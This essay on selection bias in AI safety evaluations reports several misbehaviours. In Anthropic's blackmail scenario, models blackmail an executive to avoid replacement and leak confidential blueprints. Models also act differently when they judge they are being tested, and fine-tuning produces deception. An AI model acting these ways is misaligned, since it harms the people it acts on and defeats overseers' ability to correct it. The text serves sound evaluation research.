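OpenAI describes the conversations in the set as especially prone to hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) and "not a representative slice of all production traffic". It gives a similar warning about its main test of disallowed content, which it also built around cases that existing models handled poorly. These warnings help keep readers from mistaking the absolute error rates for those of typical use, but readers could still misread the comparison between the two models, which is what the card reports.

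Once users have flagged a set of GPT-5.5's errors, OpenAI could reverse the test by running GPT-5.4 on those conversations. If GPT-5.4 looked better on them by about as much as GPT-5.5 does on the current set, most of the apparent progress would come from the choice of conversations. If GPT-5.5 did better on both sets, the improvement would be hard to dispute.

Researchers have built tests from model failures for years. *TruthfulQA*, a 2021 benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, has a filtered part, made by trying out candidate questions on GPT-3, and an unfiltered part, written without that step. Because the two parts are separate, readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the filter. This check matters most when the models compared include close relatives of the one used for filtering, the problem that Phang and colleagues found.

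### Scenarios revised until a model misbehaved

Red-teamers, who test a model by attacking it, often have no collection of past failures to draw on. They write a scenario, run it, and rewrite it if the model behaves well. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is probably the best-known result of this method.

In its main scenario, the model plays "Alex", an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is changing direction, that an executive named Kyle plans to replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can send emails without human approval. Nobody tells the model to blackmail Kyle, but Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs.

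Anthropic openly described how it developed this scenario. Using two of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, the researchers repeatedly changed the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely. Many of the changes removed harmless alternatives. The emails imply that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that whoever might succeed Kyle shared his views. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, who wrote that the team had tried hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude and that getting models to do it "wasn't trivial".

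The researchers then gave the finished scenarios to 16 models from several developers, with 100 runs each. The table shows the results for three versions. In the espionage scenario, a supposed competitor that shares the model's goal asks the model for confidential blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
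| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
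| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

These results are good estimates of how often each model fails in these particular scenarios, since luck could not turn a rare behaviour into 96 failures out of 100. But the researchers selected the scenarios without a sampling frame, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail anyone at work. Anthropic didn't claim that it was. It knew of no such case in real use and didn't expect these scenarios to be common.

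This selection weakens the comparison between models more. The researchers tuned the prompts on two Claude models, which should make those models look unusually bad. Anthropic acknowledged that a search aimed at another company's model might find scenarios in which that model fails and Claude doesn't, but it didn't conduct one. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle in the main scenario, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Qwen3-235B looks nearly harmless in the first column and worse than Claude Opus 4 in the last. This reversal has several possible explanations because the versions differ in more than the type of harm, but ranking models by their blackmail rates would clearly be a mistake.

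The selection strengthens one finding. Gemini, GPT-4.1, Grok and DeepSeek blackmailed Kyle in about 80% of runs or more, even though the researchers had not tuned the scenario on them. Their weaknesses must therefore overlap heavily with Claude's, at least for this kind of scenario. Lynch said the result shocked him.

Anthropic also ran control versions without any threat of replacement or conflict of goals. No model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Llama 4 Maverick, in one run out of 100. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict cause the behaviour. It is a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, because the team had revised the version with the threat until it produced harm.

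In a further experiment, adding a few lines to a blackmail prompt greatly reduced how often Claude Opus 4 blackmailed. Anthropic added a notice telling the model to first work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs. It stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time, and it blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It didn't commit to either in the remaining runs, so its overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on how often it blackmailed in them. Without the notice, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on the version.

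Anthropic suggests that its scenarios may therefore underestimate how badly models would behave in a situation they took to be real. That's possible, but the comparison sorts runs by whether the model concluded that the scenario was real or an evaluation, rather than assigning them at random. The model reached that conclusion in the same chain of reasoning that led to its decision, so whatever pushed it towards the conclusion may also have pushed it towards blackmail. The researchers also warned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its output.

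#### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is the most sustained criticism of this kind of work. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compares research on "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that humans don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a new compound word. They recorded the impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unwittingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

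Summerfield and colleagues argue that the blackmail scenario has the same weakness. It shows that models can produce unethical behaviour, but it reveals little about how prone they are to it or how common it would be in the real world, because nobody knows what the models would do in a less contrived situation. They also object to dramatic cover stories. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and readers find that sinister. They propose testing whether a model wavers in the same way when it is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better.

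On the blackmail study, the two sides hardly disagree about prevalence, since Anthropic made the same reservation. The complaint that studies lack control conditions is about the field as a whole and fits this study less well, because the researchers ran controls. The dessert test was a reply to shutdown experiments, where the model receives contradictory orders. No order in the blackmail scenario calls for blackmail, and when Anthropic added explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Simple obedience doesn't explain this behavior. A version with the same structure and no melodrama would still be worth running, because Anthropic's controls removed much of the drama along with the motive.

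Summerfield and colleagues also anticipated the objection that anecdotes are good enough for a researcher who cares about worst cases. They replied that a single episode doesn't distinguish a tendency from an accident, just as one wrong "out" call doesn't show whether a tennis player is cheating or misjudged the serve. The blackmail study's 100 runs on each of 16 models show that the behaviour recurs, but they all used one scenario, so they leave open how many other scenarios would produce it.

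*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day Anthropic published its results, defended artificial scenarios before the criticism appeared. It called for a quantitative measure of how "agentic" a prompt is, meaning roughly how strongly it pushes a model towards drastic action. Researchers could then compare contrived prompts with the ones that businesses write. This would show how far a hand-made scenario is from ordinary use, although the scenario would still not be a random sample.

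Revising a prompt until a model misbehaves might also select for hints about what the researcher wants, like those Nim's trainers gave him. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on experiments in which models behave differently when told they are being monitored. They found that models often classified a conversation as an evaluation even when the system prompt described a real deployment, and did so 13 to 27 percentage points more often when the text was in the style of an AI researcher. They argue that some apparent scheming may be an attempt to please. The blackmail data don't fit this explanation well, since Claude Opus 4 misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, but their study didn't examine that scenario.

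The scenario helped with diagnosis, whatever the rate means. In a later post, Anthropic considered several explanations for the blackmail, including that its training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. It concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, because Claude had not learned how to act in such situations and fell back on patterns from its initial training on text. A company can look for a cause like that by studying a single reliable failure, without knowing how common the failure is.

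### Eight questions about emergent misalignment

After running a test, researchers can also keep only the questions that gave the clearest results. Other researchers then adopt those questions as a standard, and readers of later studies can no longer see why they were chosen.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that further training GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Their best-known results come from eight open-ended prompts, including a remark that the user is bored and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Choosing prompts because they bring out an effect exaggerates how often it appears. Betley and colleagues addressed this by also testing 48 questions they had registered in advance, so the trained model's answers could not affect which questions were included.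 Summerfield and colleagues criticised the field but singled out this work for its care in testing how far the behaviour generalises.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) reused the eight questions to study whether harmful behaviour can stay hidden until a trigger appears. Saxena trained three small open models on harmful medical advice in which every request ended with an instruction to answer between certain tags. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of the test questions with that instruction, and to between 0% and 1% without it. Saxena chose the eight questions to make his results comparable with earlier work, and argued that they had given consistent signals across several studies despite their small number.

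We would expect consistent signals from questions that somebody picked for giving a signal. This doesn't undermine Saxena's main comparison, because the same questions appear with and without the trigger, and a difference of that size needs an explanation. But the near-zero rates show only that the models seldom misbehaved on eight particular questions, which is weak evidence that the harmful behaviour stayed confined to the trigger.

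The sample is also smaller than it looks. Saxena collected 50 answers to each question, or 400 per condition. But suppose a model's true rate of misaligned answers varies across possible questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even if someone had drawn the eight at random, the standard error from the choice of questions alone would be

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 5.3 \text{ percentage points,}$$

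and no number of extra answers per question would reduce it. With 56 questions it would be 2 points.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured what the eight questions miss. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items from established benchmarks, divided among eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and help with dangerous activities. They trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets, which gave 104 altered models. For each one they left out test items from the subject it had been trained on, so that a model trained on insecure code could not score as misaligned merely for writing more of it. They then compared it with the same model before training. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate after, the reported shift is

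$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the training used up. For 12 of the data sets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls hardly changed, so the wording of the test items can't explain the shifts.

The researchers gave the same 104 models the original eight questions and the extended set of 56, and had the same two judges score all the answers. The original eight were a good gauge of overall severity. Their rate correlated at 0.84 with the average shift across all behaviours, compared with 0.90 for the extended set. The eight questions can therefore help a good deal in judging roughly which of two training runs did more damage.

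The eight questions were much worse at showing what kind of damage it was. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of altered models with identical rates on these questions, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, usually deception. The eight questions explained 79% of the variation in hostility towards humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. That seems natural, since they include how a model would rule the world but give it little occasion to lie. Adding the other 48 questions only reduced the unexplained share of variation in the full profiles from 40.5% to 35.8%.

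The most worrying results for an auditor are the rates of zero. Training on insecure code produced an emergent misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. Training on one set of wrong mathematics answers also produced a rate of 0.00, but deception shifted by 0.31. A team that relied on the eight questions would have reported no emergent misalignment in either case.

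Deception was already common before training, with rates between 0.46 and 0.70, so a shift of 0.31 corresponds to a rise of only about 9 to 17 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues didn't put the eight questions to the untrained models, so the rates on those questions are absolute, while EMERGE measures change. They also trained each model only once on each data set, so another training run could give a different profile. EMERGE's coverage is far broader than that of the eight questions, but its items don't mirror any population of real conversations either, so its results show which behaviours changed under test but not how often a user would encounter them.

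### A score checked against its own evidence

The circularity that affects prompt selection can also affect how a team checks its judge. Reading long outputs takes a long time, so teams use quick scores and then need to show that they work. They often do this by comparing the scores with another quick label, such as whether the output contains a phrase typical of refusals. If both depend on the same few words, they will agree whether or not either is right, and the comparison will not reveal the judge's consistent errors.

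Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, tested this under controlled conditions with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Two small models answered each question, and a score measured how much the wording differed in the first part of their answers. A system might use such a score to decide which questions to send to a stronger model. For comparison, the study used an easily computed label, based on whether the reference answer's wording appeared in the same stretch of text, and a proper label for correctness.

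They measured agreement by the area under the curve, or AUC: the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The quantity of interest is the gap

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\text{score, cheap label}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{score, correctness}).$$

With the first 50 characters, the score reached 0.697 against the proxy label and 0.513 against correctness, a gap of 0.184, and the score against correctness was statistically equivalent to chance. When Weon and Kang lengthened the stretch of text and changed nothing else, the gap fell to at most 0.045 at 120 characters and above. Someone who looked only at agreement with the proxy label would have chosen the 50-character version as the best validated, even though it was useless for its purpose.

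The gap narrowed at greater lengths mainly because the agreement that had made the score look good disappeared. The score was still weak, with an AUC for correctness of only about 0.53 at 160 and 200 characters and 0.555 to 0.603 at 1,000 characters or more.

Computing the rule-based label from the whole answer, an obvious repair, would have hidden the fault in this experiment. The gap shrank to 0.016 because the 50-character score was close to chance against both labels. Weon and Kang instead applied the labelling rule only to the text after the first 50 characters, which the score had not used. The score still predicted this label, with an AUC of 0.634. An answer's opening evidently helps predict the wording that follows, even when it doesn't help predict whether the answer is right.

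Stock phrases seem to be part of the reason. On OR-Bench, a collection of prompts for studying refusals, the researchers removed each model's habitual opening phrases and recomputed the score. Its agreement with a keyword label for refusal fell from 0.866 to 0.596, while deleting the same amount of text at random places lowered it by only 0.042. Agreement with actual differences in refusal stayed at chance throughout. On HotpotQA, removing habitual opening phrases had a much smaller effect, so most of the association there remains unexplained.

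Weon and Kang open their paper with a more striking safety example from the XSTest prompt set, where a score reached 0.985 when measured against refusal keywords but 0.592 against a judge's reading of the full responses. They warn that the verdict on this case no longer held after the labels were checked. The judge reported that the two models disagreed about whether to refuse on 15.6% of the prompts checked, while human readers found disagreement on 2.8%. With so few real disagreements, there was usually too little data for any verdict.

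This is evidence that the fault can occur, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. The experiments used one pair of small models, and no deployed system is known to rely on a 50-character score like this one. Of the 20 combinations of task and text length examined, 13 gave no verdict, five raised no concern, and only the 50-character HotpotQA case had a score with no demonstrated ability to rank what it was supposed to measure. Checking for the fault elsewhere requires the full outputs and a record of which part of them each label was based on. Weon and Kang could run their check on only three of 11 cases from other people's work.

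## Defining test regions by criteria from outside the results

An auditor can avoid this kind of selection by defining her test regions with information from outside the results. The work has six steps.

1. *Name the harm and the population.* "Bad medical advice" is too vague to test. "Failing to warn an adult patient about a dangerous combination of two drugs" names both a failure and the people it would affect.
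2. *Write an inclusion rule.* A person who has seen no outputs must be able to apply it. "Questions that mention two drugs from this list" passes that test. "Questions on which the model sounds overconfident" fails it, because nobody can apply the rule without reading the answers. The auditor can check a rule by having two people sort the same fifty candidate prompts separately and seeing where they disagree.
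3. *Build the sampling frame.* It should contain every prompt the rule admits, or as many as she can reach, because the result won't cover the rest.
4. *Draw at random.* She records the random seed, so that nobody can quietly draw again. Someone then checks the drawn prompts against the rule before the model sees them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, describes a prompt set that counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong.
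5. *Fix the list and the judge.* The judge's instructions, the number of runs per prompt and the planned comparisons all belong in a dated record. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends also registering the failure rate that the test should be able to detect and the criteria for a decision.
6. *Run everything and report every region.* If a prompt turns out to be defective, she drops it only under a rule she wrote beforehand.

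The auditor may choose a test region because she suspects the model will fail there. Her suspicion may come from a pharmacist who distrusts the model in that region, or from something odd she noticed while trying the model out, provided those outputs stay out of the report. She may not choose a region because of failures in the data she is about to publish. The average result over ten regions chosen on suspicion doesn't describe how the model performs in ordinary use.

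### Laws and company policies

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took its test regions from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Zeng and colleagues sorted the contents into 314 specific risks in 45 broader groups, and produced the 5,694 prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater later ran repeatedly. The documents existed before any of the 22 models were tested, so chance variation in the outputs could not affect which topics entered the test. Company policies are a less neutral source than laws, because each developer writes its own policy and can leave out whatever its model handles badly.

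An outside list also reveals gaps in existing benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues checked three earlier benchmarks against their 45 groups. The broadest, SALAD-Bench, combines eight other benchmarks and covered 32 of the groups, while HarmBench covered 12. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as ruling on a loan application, although EU, US and Chinese rules all address it. When Zeng and colleagues tested this topic, most models made the decision without cautioning against using it in practice. A team that picked its topics from past failures could easily have missed this one, because untested topics have no recorded failures.

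*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) did a similar check on a larger scale, matching 194,955 benchmark questions to the EU AI Act's systemic-risk framework. None of them addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or the ability to do AI research.

But a law names a harm without specifying how people will ask for it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the main EU, US and Chinese frameworks have increased the demand for measurable safety evidence but don't mandate any particular benchmark. Someone still has to write the prompts, and the result can depend heavily on who writes them.

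*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), the successor to AIR-Bench, shows how much a model's score can depend on the prompts used to test a legal category. Naphade used an automated pipeline to collect new regulations, which added 21 risks to the original 314, and regenerated all the old prompts. Naphade then gave 14 models both the 2024 prompts and the new English ones, with the same judge and a scale on which 1 means refusal. The average score fell by 0.06, but the change varied widely between models. Kimi K2 dropped from 0.81 to 0.62, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Kimi therefore looked much safer than Llama on the 2024 prompts and slightly less safe on the new ones, though the two sets cover nearly the same legal categories.

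A list of laws is also a poor guide to how much each topic matters. Naphade's test uses the same number of prompts for every category, however often people ask about it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real conversations. On the AIR-Bench prompts, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of requests about hate and 2.2% of those about self-harm. Requests about hate were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the estimated exposure is about six times as high for hate as for self-harm. This estimate assumes that the model would handle real requests as it handled the benchmark's, which nobody has checked.

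### Hazard lists and severity ratings

Industry bodies also write lists of hazards. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes companies and academics. An MLCommons working group agreed on 12 hazards and hired suppliers to write prompts for each, split evenly between two kinds of user. The "naive" user asks for something harmful outright, and the "knowledgeable" user adds a cover story, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

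MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one, while the other stays confidential and is used for the official grade. Because the split was random, a model should do about equally well on both. If it does much better on the practice set, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts.

The random draw makes the official set representative only of the pool that the suppliers wrote. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this pool contains no recorded user conversations and no prompts from expert attackers. The categories are also coarse, with medical, legal, financial and electoral advice all in one. An auditor who borrows a category should also check its judging rule. AILuminate puts inaccurate medical advice outside its scope and accepts any medical advice that carries a disclaimer, so a chatbot could pass after recommending a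 lethal combination of drugs if it also suggested seeing a doctor.

Laws and hazard lists don't establish which failures would do the most damage, so an auditor may want experts to rate severity. Their ratings direct testing towards serious failures, including rare ones that a search by failure rate would miss. The raters should see the prompt and a description of the failure but no transcripts, because a vivid output could raise the rating for its topic. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity. Of these, 14 gave a principled reason for their levels, and many of the rest relied on their creators' judgment or on labels from a language model.

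### Prompt generators fixed in advance

A generator can turn a category into prompts without a person selecting them. In Naphade's pipeline, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, writes eight candidate prompts for each risk, each in the voice of a randomly chosen persona. A larger model critiques the drafts, and the small one rewrites them. A human reviewer may then choose the five strongest; otherwise, the pipeline keeps the first five.

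Keeping the first five is crude but safe, because the choice can't depend on how the tested models respond. Choosing the strongest five is safe only if the reviewer hasn't seen those responses, and having to judge strength may tempt the reviewer to look. Naphade based his decision to renew the prompts on results, since newer models were refusing the older kind. But he replaced all of the old prompts, not just those that models refused, so no prompt was kept because of its own score. A team that kept adjusting the generator until the scores fell would be doing a more automated version of what Anthropic did with its blackmail scenario.

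The price is that the population becomes "whatever this generator writes". GPT-5.4-mini also served as the judge, so any blind spot it has could affect both the questions and the marking. Generated prompts also tend to come in families. For the 2024 benchmark, Zeng and colleagues rewrote base prompts in an uncommon dialect and again with an appeal to authority, and 5,694 is exactly three times 1,898. If one version of a prompt fails, the other two are more likely to fail as well. Kaur gives the standard correction for the effective number of prompts,

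$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c},$$

where $m$ is the size of a family and $c$ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With families of three and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 5,694 prompts carry about as much information as 2,847 unrelated ones.

### The failures of other models

Prompts chosen because other models failed on them are only partly independent of a new model's results. The new model's outputs played no part in the choice, so chance variation in those outputs can't have affected it. But as with models A and B earlier, the more weaknesses the models share, the further the new model's failure rate on these prompts will exceed its rate for the topic as a whole. If the same judge scores the new model, the judge's consistent errors will affect both the choice of prompts and the new scores.

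Evidence from knowledge tests suggests that different models' failures overlap heavily. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if each model had got 80% of the questions wrong, we would expect only about three such questions if the models failed independently. Some of the 160 may have a wrong answer key, but a shared scoring error would be no better for an auditor.

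Models also tend to fail in the same way. On one leaderboard of 71 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so collecting failures from several developers doesn't guarantee independence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed an item picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

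These percentages describe pairs or groups of models that failed on the same question, so they don't measure how often one model's failure predicts another's. In the Colombian test, only 1.6% of the questions were missed by all 15 models. A wrong multiple-choice answer is also not the same as a safety failure.

An auditor can get most of the benefit of knowing where other models failed by reusing the topic instead of the prompts. If other models handled questions about overdoses badly, she can make overdoses a test region, write an inclusion rule for it and draw new prompts. If she does reuse the old prompts, she should report the result as a failure rate on prompts that other models failed, and leave those models out of the comparison.

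### An audit of drug-interaction advice

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot fails to warn about a dangerous combination of drugs. Medical researchers already use published interaction lists as the standard for such questions. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5's answers about intensive-care patients with those of UpToDate, a commercial reference tool. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* mentions another such database, Lexicomp, along with expert opinion.

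Our auditor takes the interactions graded as serious in a published list and sorts them into ten drug groups. She separates the groups because *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's reliability varied with the class of drug. She combines each group with two types of user, patients and nurses, and two types of wording, direct and indirect. The user either asks directly whether two drugs are safe together, or asks for help with a headache and mentions one of the drugs in passing. She expects more failures with the indirect wording because *RxSafeBench* (2025), which tested models on 2,443 simulated consultations, found that they struggled especially when a risk was implied.

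This gives 40 regions. For each, she draws 100 drug pairs at random and puts them into templates she has already settled on, making 4,000 prompts in all. Some of the patient templates have misspellings and missing punctuation. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) used correct grammar throughout and acknowledged that real patients may phrase things differently. She also adds some harmless pairs, because otherwise a chatbot that warned against every combination would get a perfect score.

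The judge compares each answer with the list and doesn't rely on its own knowledge of drugs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 4% on direct questions and 12% on indirect ones, regardless of drug group or type of user. With 2,000 prompts for each wording, she will measure the gap of 8 percentage points with a standard error of less than one point. She will also find that failure rates are similar across drug groups.

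A colleague starts with a pilot of 40 prompts for each of the ten drug groups, mixing the two wordings at random, and reports the two groups with the most failures. The true failure rate in every group is 8%, but those two will average nearly 14% in the pilot. He may conclude that the chatbot has a problem with, say, blood thinners and antidepressants. Fresh prompts from those groups would give a rate of about 8%, but they wouldn't reveal the problem with indirect questions, because he didn't define his regions by wording.

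The auditor's figures count each drug pair on the list equally, although patients ask about some pairs far more often than others. Only a sample from real conversations could correct for that. Her audit also can't detect a failure to warn about an interaction that the list omits. If the list is wrong about a pair, she will count a correct answer as a failure.

### What outside categories miss

She found the problem with indirect questions because someone had already published a warning about implied risks. Without that warning, she might have used only direct wording and reported a reassuring 4%. The main objection to outside criteria is that they reflect what people already worry about, so a model may fail somewhere nobody thought to list.

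The review by Yu and colleagues suggests that the worry is justified. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 170 tested only known risks with predetermined prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of already anticipated risks, and just two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 specified which risks they covered and which they left out, so readers could easily mistake a good score on the others for proof that a model is safe.

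The remedy is to use a search to propose regions and then test them separately. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly treats free-form red-teaming as useful for generating test items but insufficient for standardized measurement. A red-teamer who came across the headache question could give the auditor a description, such as "the user mentions the second drug without asking about it". A person who has seen no outputs can apply that description, so the auditor can use it as an inclusion rule and draw new prompts from the region. If the red-teamer can describe the discovery only as "prompts like the ones that worked", the auditor does not yet have a region to test.

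Filling in missing regions by search doesn't make the prompts resemble what people type. Kaur measured how far two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real user queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 when compared by their words and 0.19 when compared by numerical representations of their meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was about 0.06 on both measures. On a separate measure of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents ordinary use.

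Part of the gap in similarity arises because real users ask about everything from recipes to tax returns. Such a varied collection will have a low average similarity to almost anything, perhaps even to a second sample of itself. Whatever the exact ratio, a clean run on AdvBench gives no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary conversations without a further assumption linking the two.

Kaur notes that this comparison is limited because the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, and a collection of attacks is supposed to look different. AdvBench and HarmBench could be far from everyday questions but close to what real attackers type, or far from both. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show which is true, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

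## Sampling test prompts from real use

A company that already runs a chatbot can draw test prompts from its own logs, which also show how often people raise each topic. But the logs hold conversations with the old model, and the company wants to test a new one that nobody has used yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles this with deployment simulation, which replays old conversations up to a user's message and has the new model answer.

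### How deployment simulation works

Let $Y$ be the model in use and $X$ the candidate to replace it.

1. *Sample.* The team draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with $Y$, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the *prefix*) and discards the rest, including $Y$'s reply.
2. *Regenerate.* $X$ writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the real product.
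3. *Look for surprises.* An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. *Estimate.* The team fixes a judge's instructions for each category $c$ of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the judge flags, written $r_c(X \to Y)$, is the forecast.
5. *Check.* If the company releases $X$, the team runs the same judge on $X$'s real conversations and compares the forecast with the rate there, $r_c(X)$.

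The prefixes are chosen without using $X$'s outputs, and every eligible message has the same known chance of selection. This meets both conditions for an unbiased rate, but only for the sampling frame. In OpenAI's main study, the frame was ChatGPT traffic from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files.

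Real prefixes also give a model fewer hints that it is in a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label conversations as real use or evaluation, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests. Auditors therefore have a good reason to prefer real prefixes if they worry that models behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to in the blackmail scenario.

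### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study covers four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 was the judge throughout. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4 they registered their forecasts, scoring rule and statistical tests.

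The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. It says this was before the release, but it defines the measurement window as opening seven days after release, and the window opened on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. Either way, the forecasts came before the window opened. On 20 April, after the window had closed, the team filed new forecasts from an improved simulation. By their account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind to the outcomes, although they came after the release. The team then found an error in each of the two baselines, and correcting these errors made the simulation look less good.

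One baseline assumed that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The other used OpenAI's *challenging prompts*, real conversations the company had collected because earlier models misbehaved in them. For each category, the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the results of three earlier models, and used it to convert the failure rate on these prompts into a forecast for ordinary traffic. Three points are very few for fitting a line, which puts this baseline at a disadvantage.

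Challenging prompts exist only for the nine categories of disallowed content. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Unsafe on challenging prompts | Forecast from challenging prompts | Forecast from simulation | Rate in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
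| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation's forecasts were closer than those from the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories, though six of its nine forecasts were too low. On the registered test of average accuracy, the p-value for its advantage was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues don't treat the last figure as a confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

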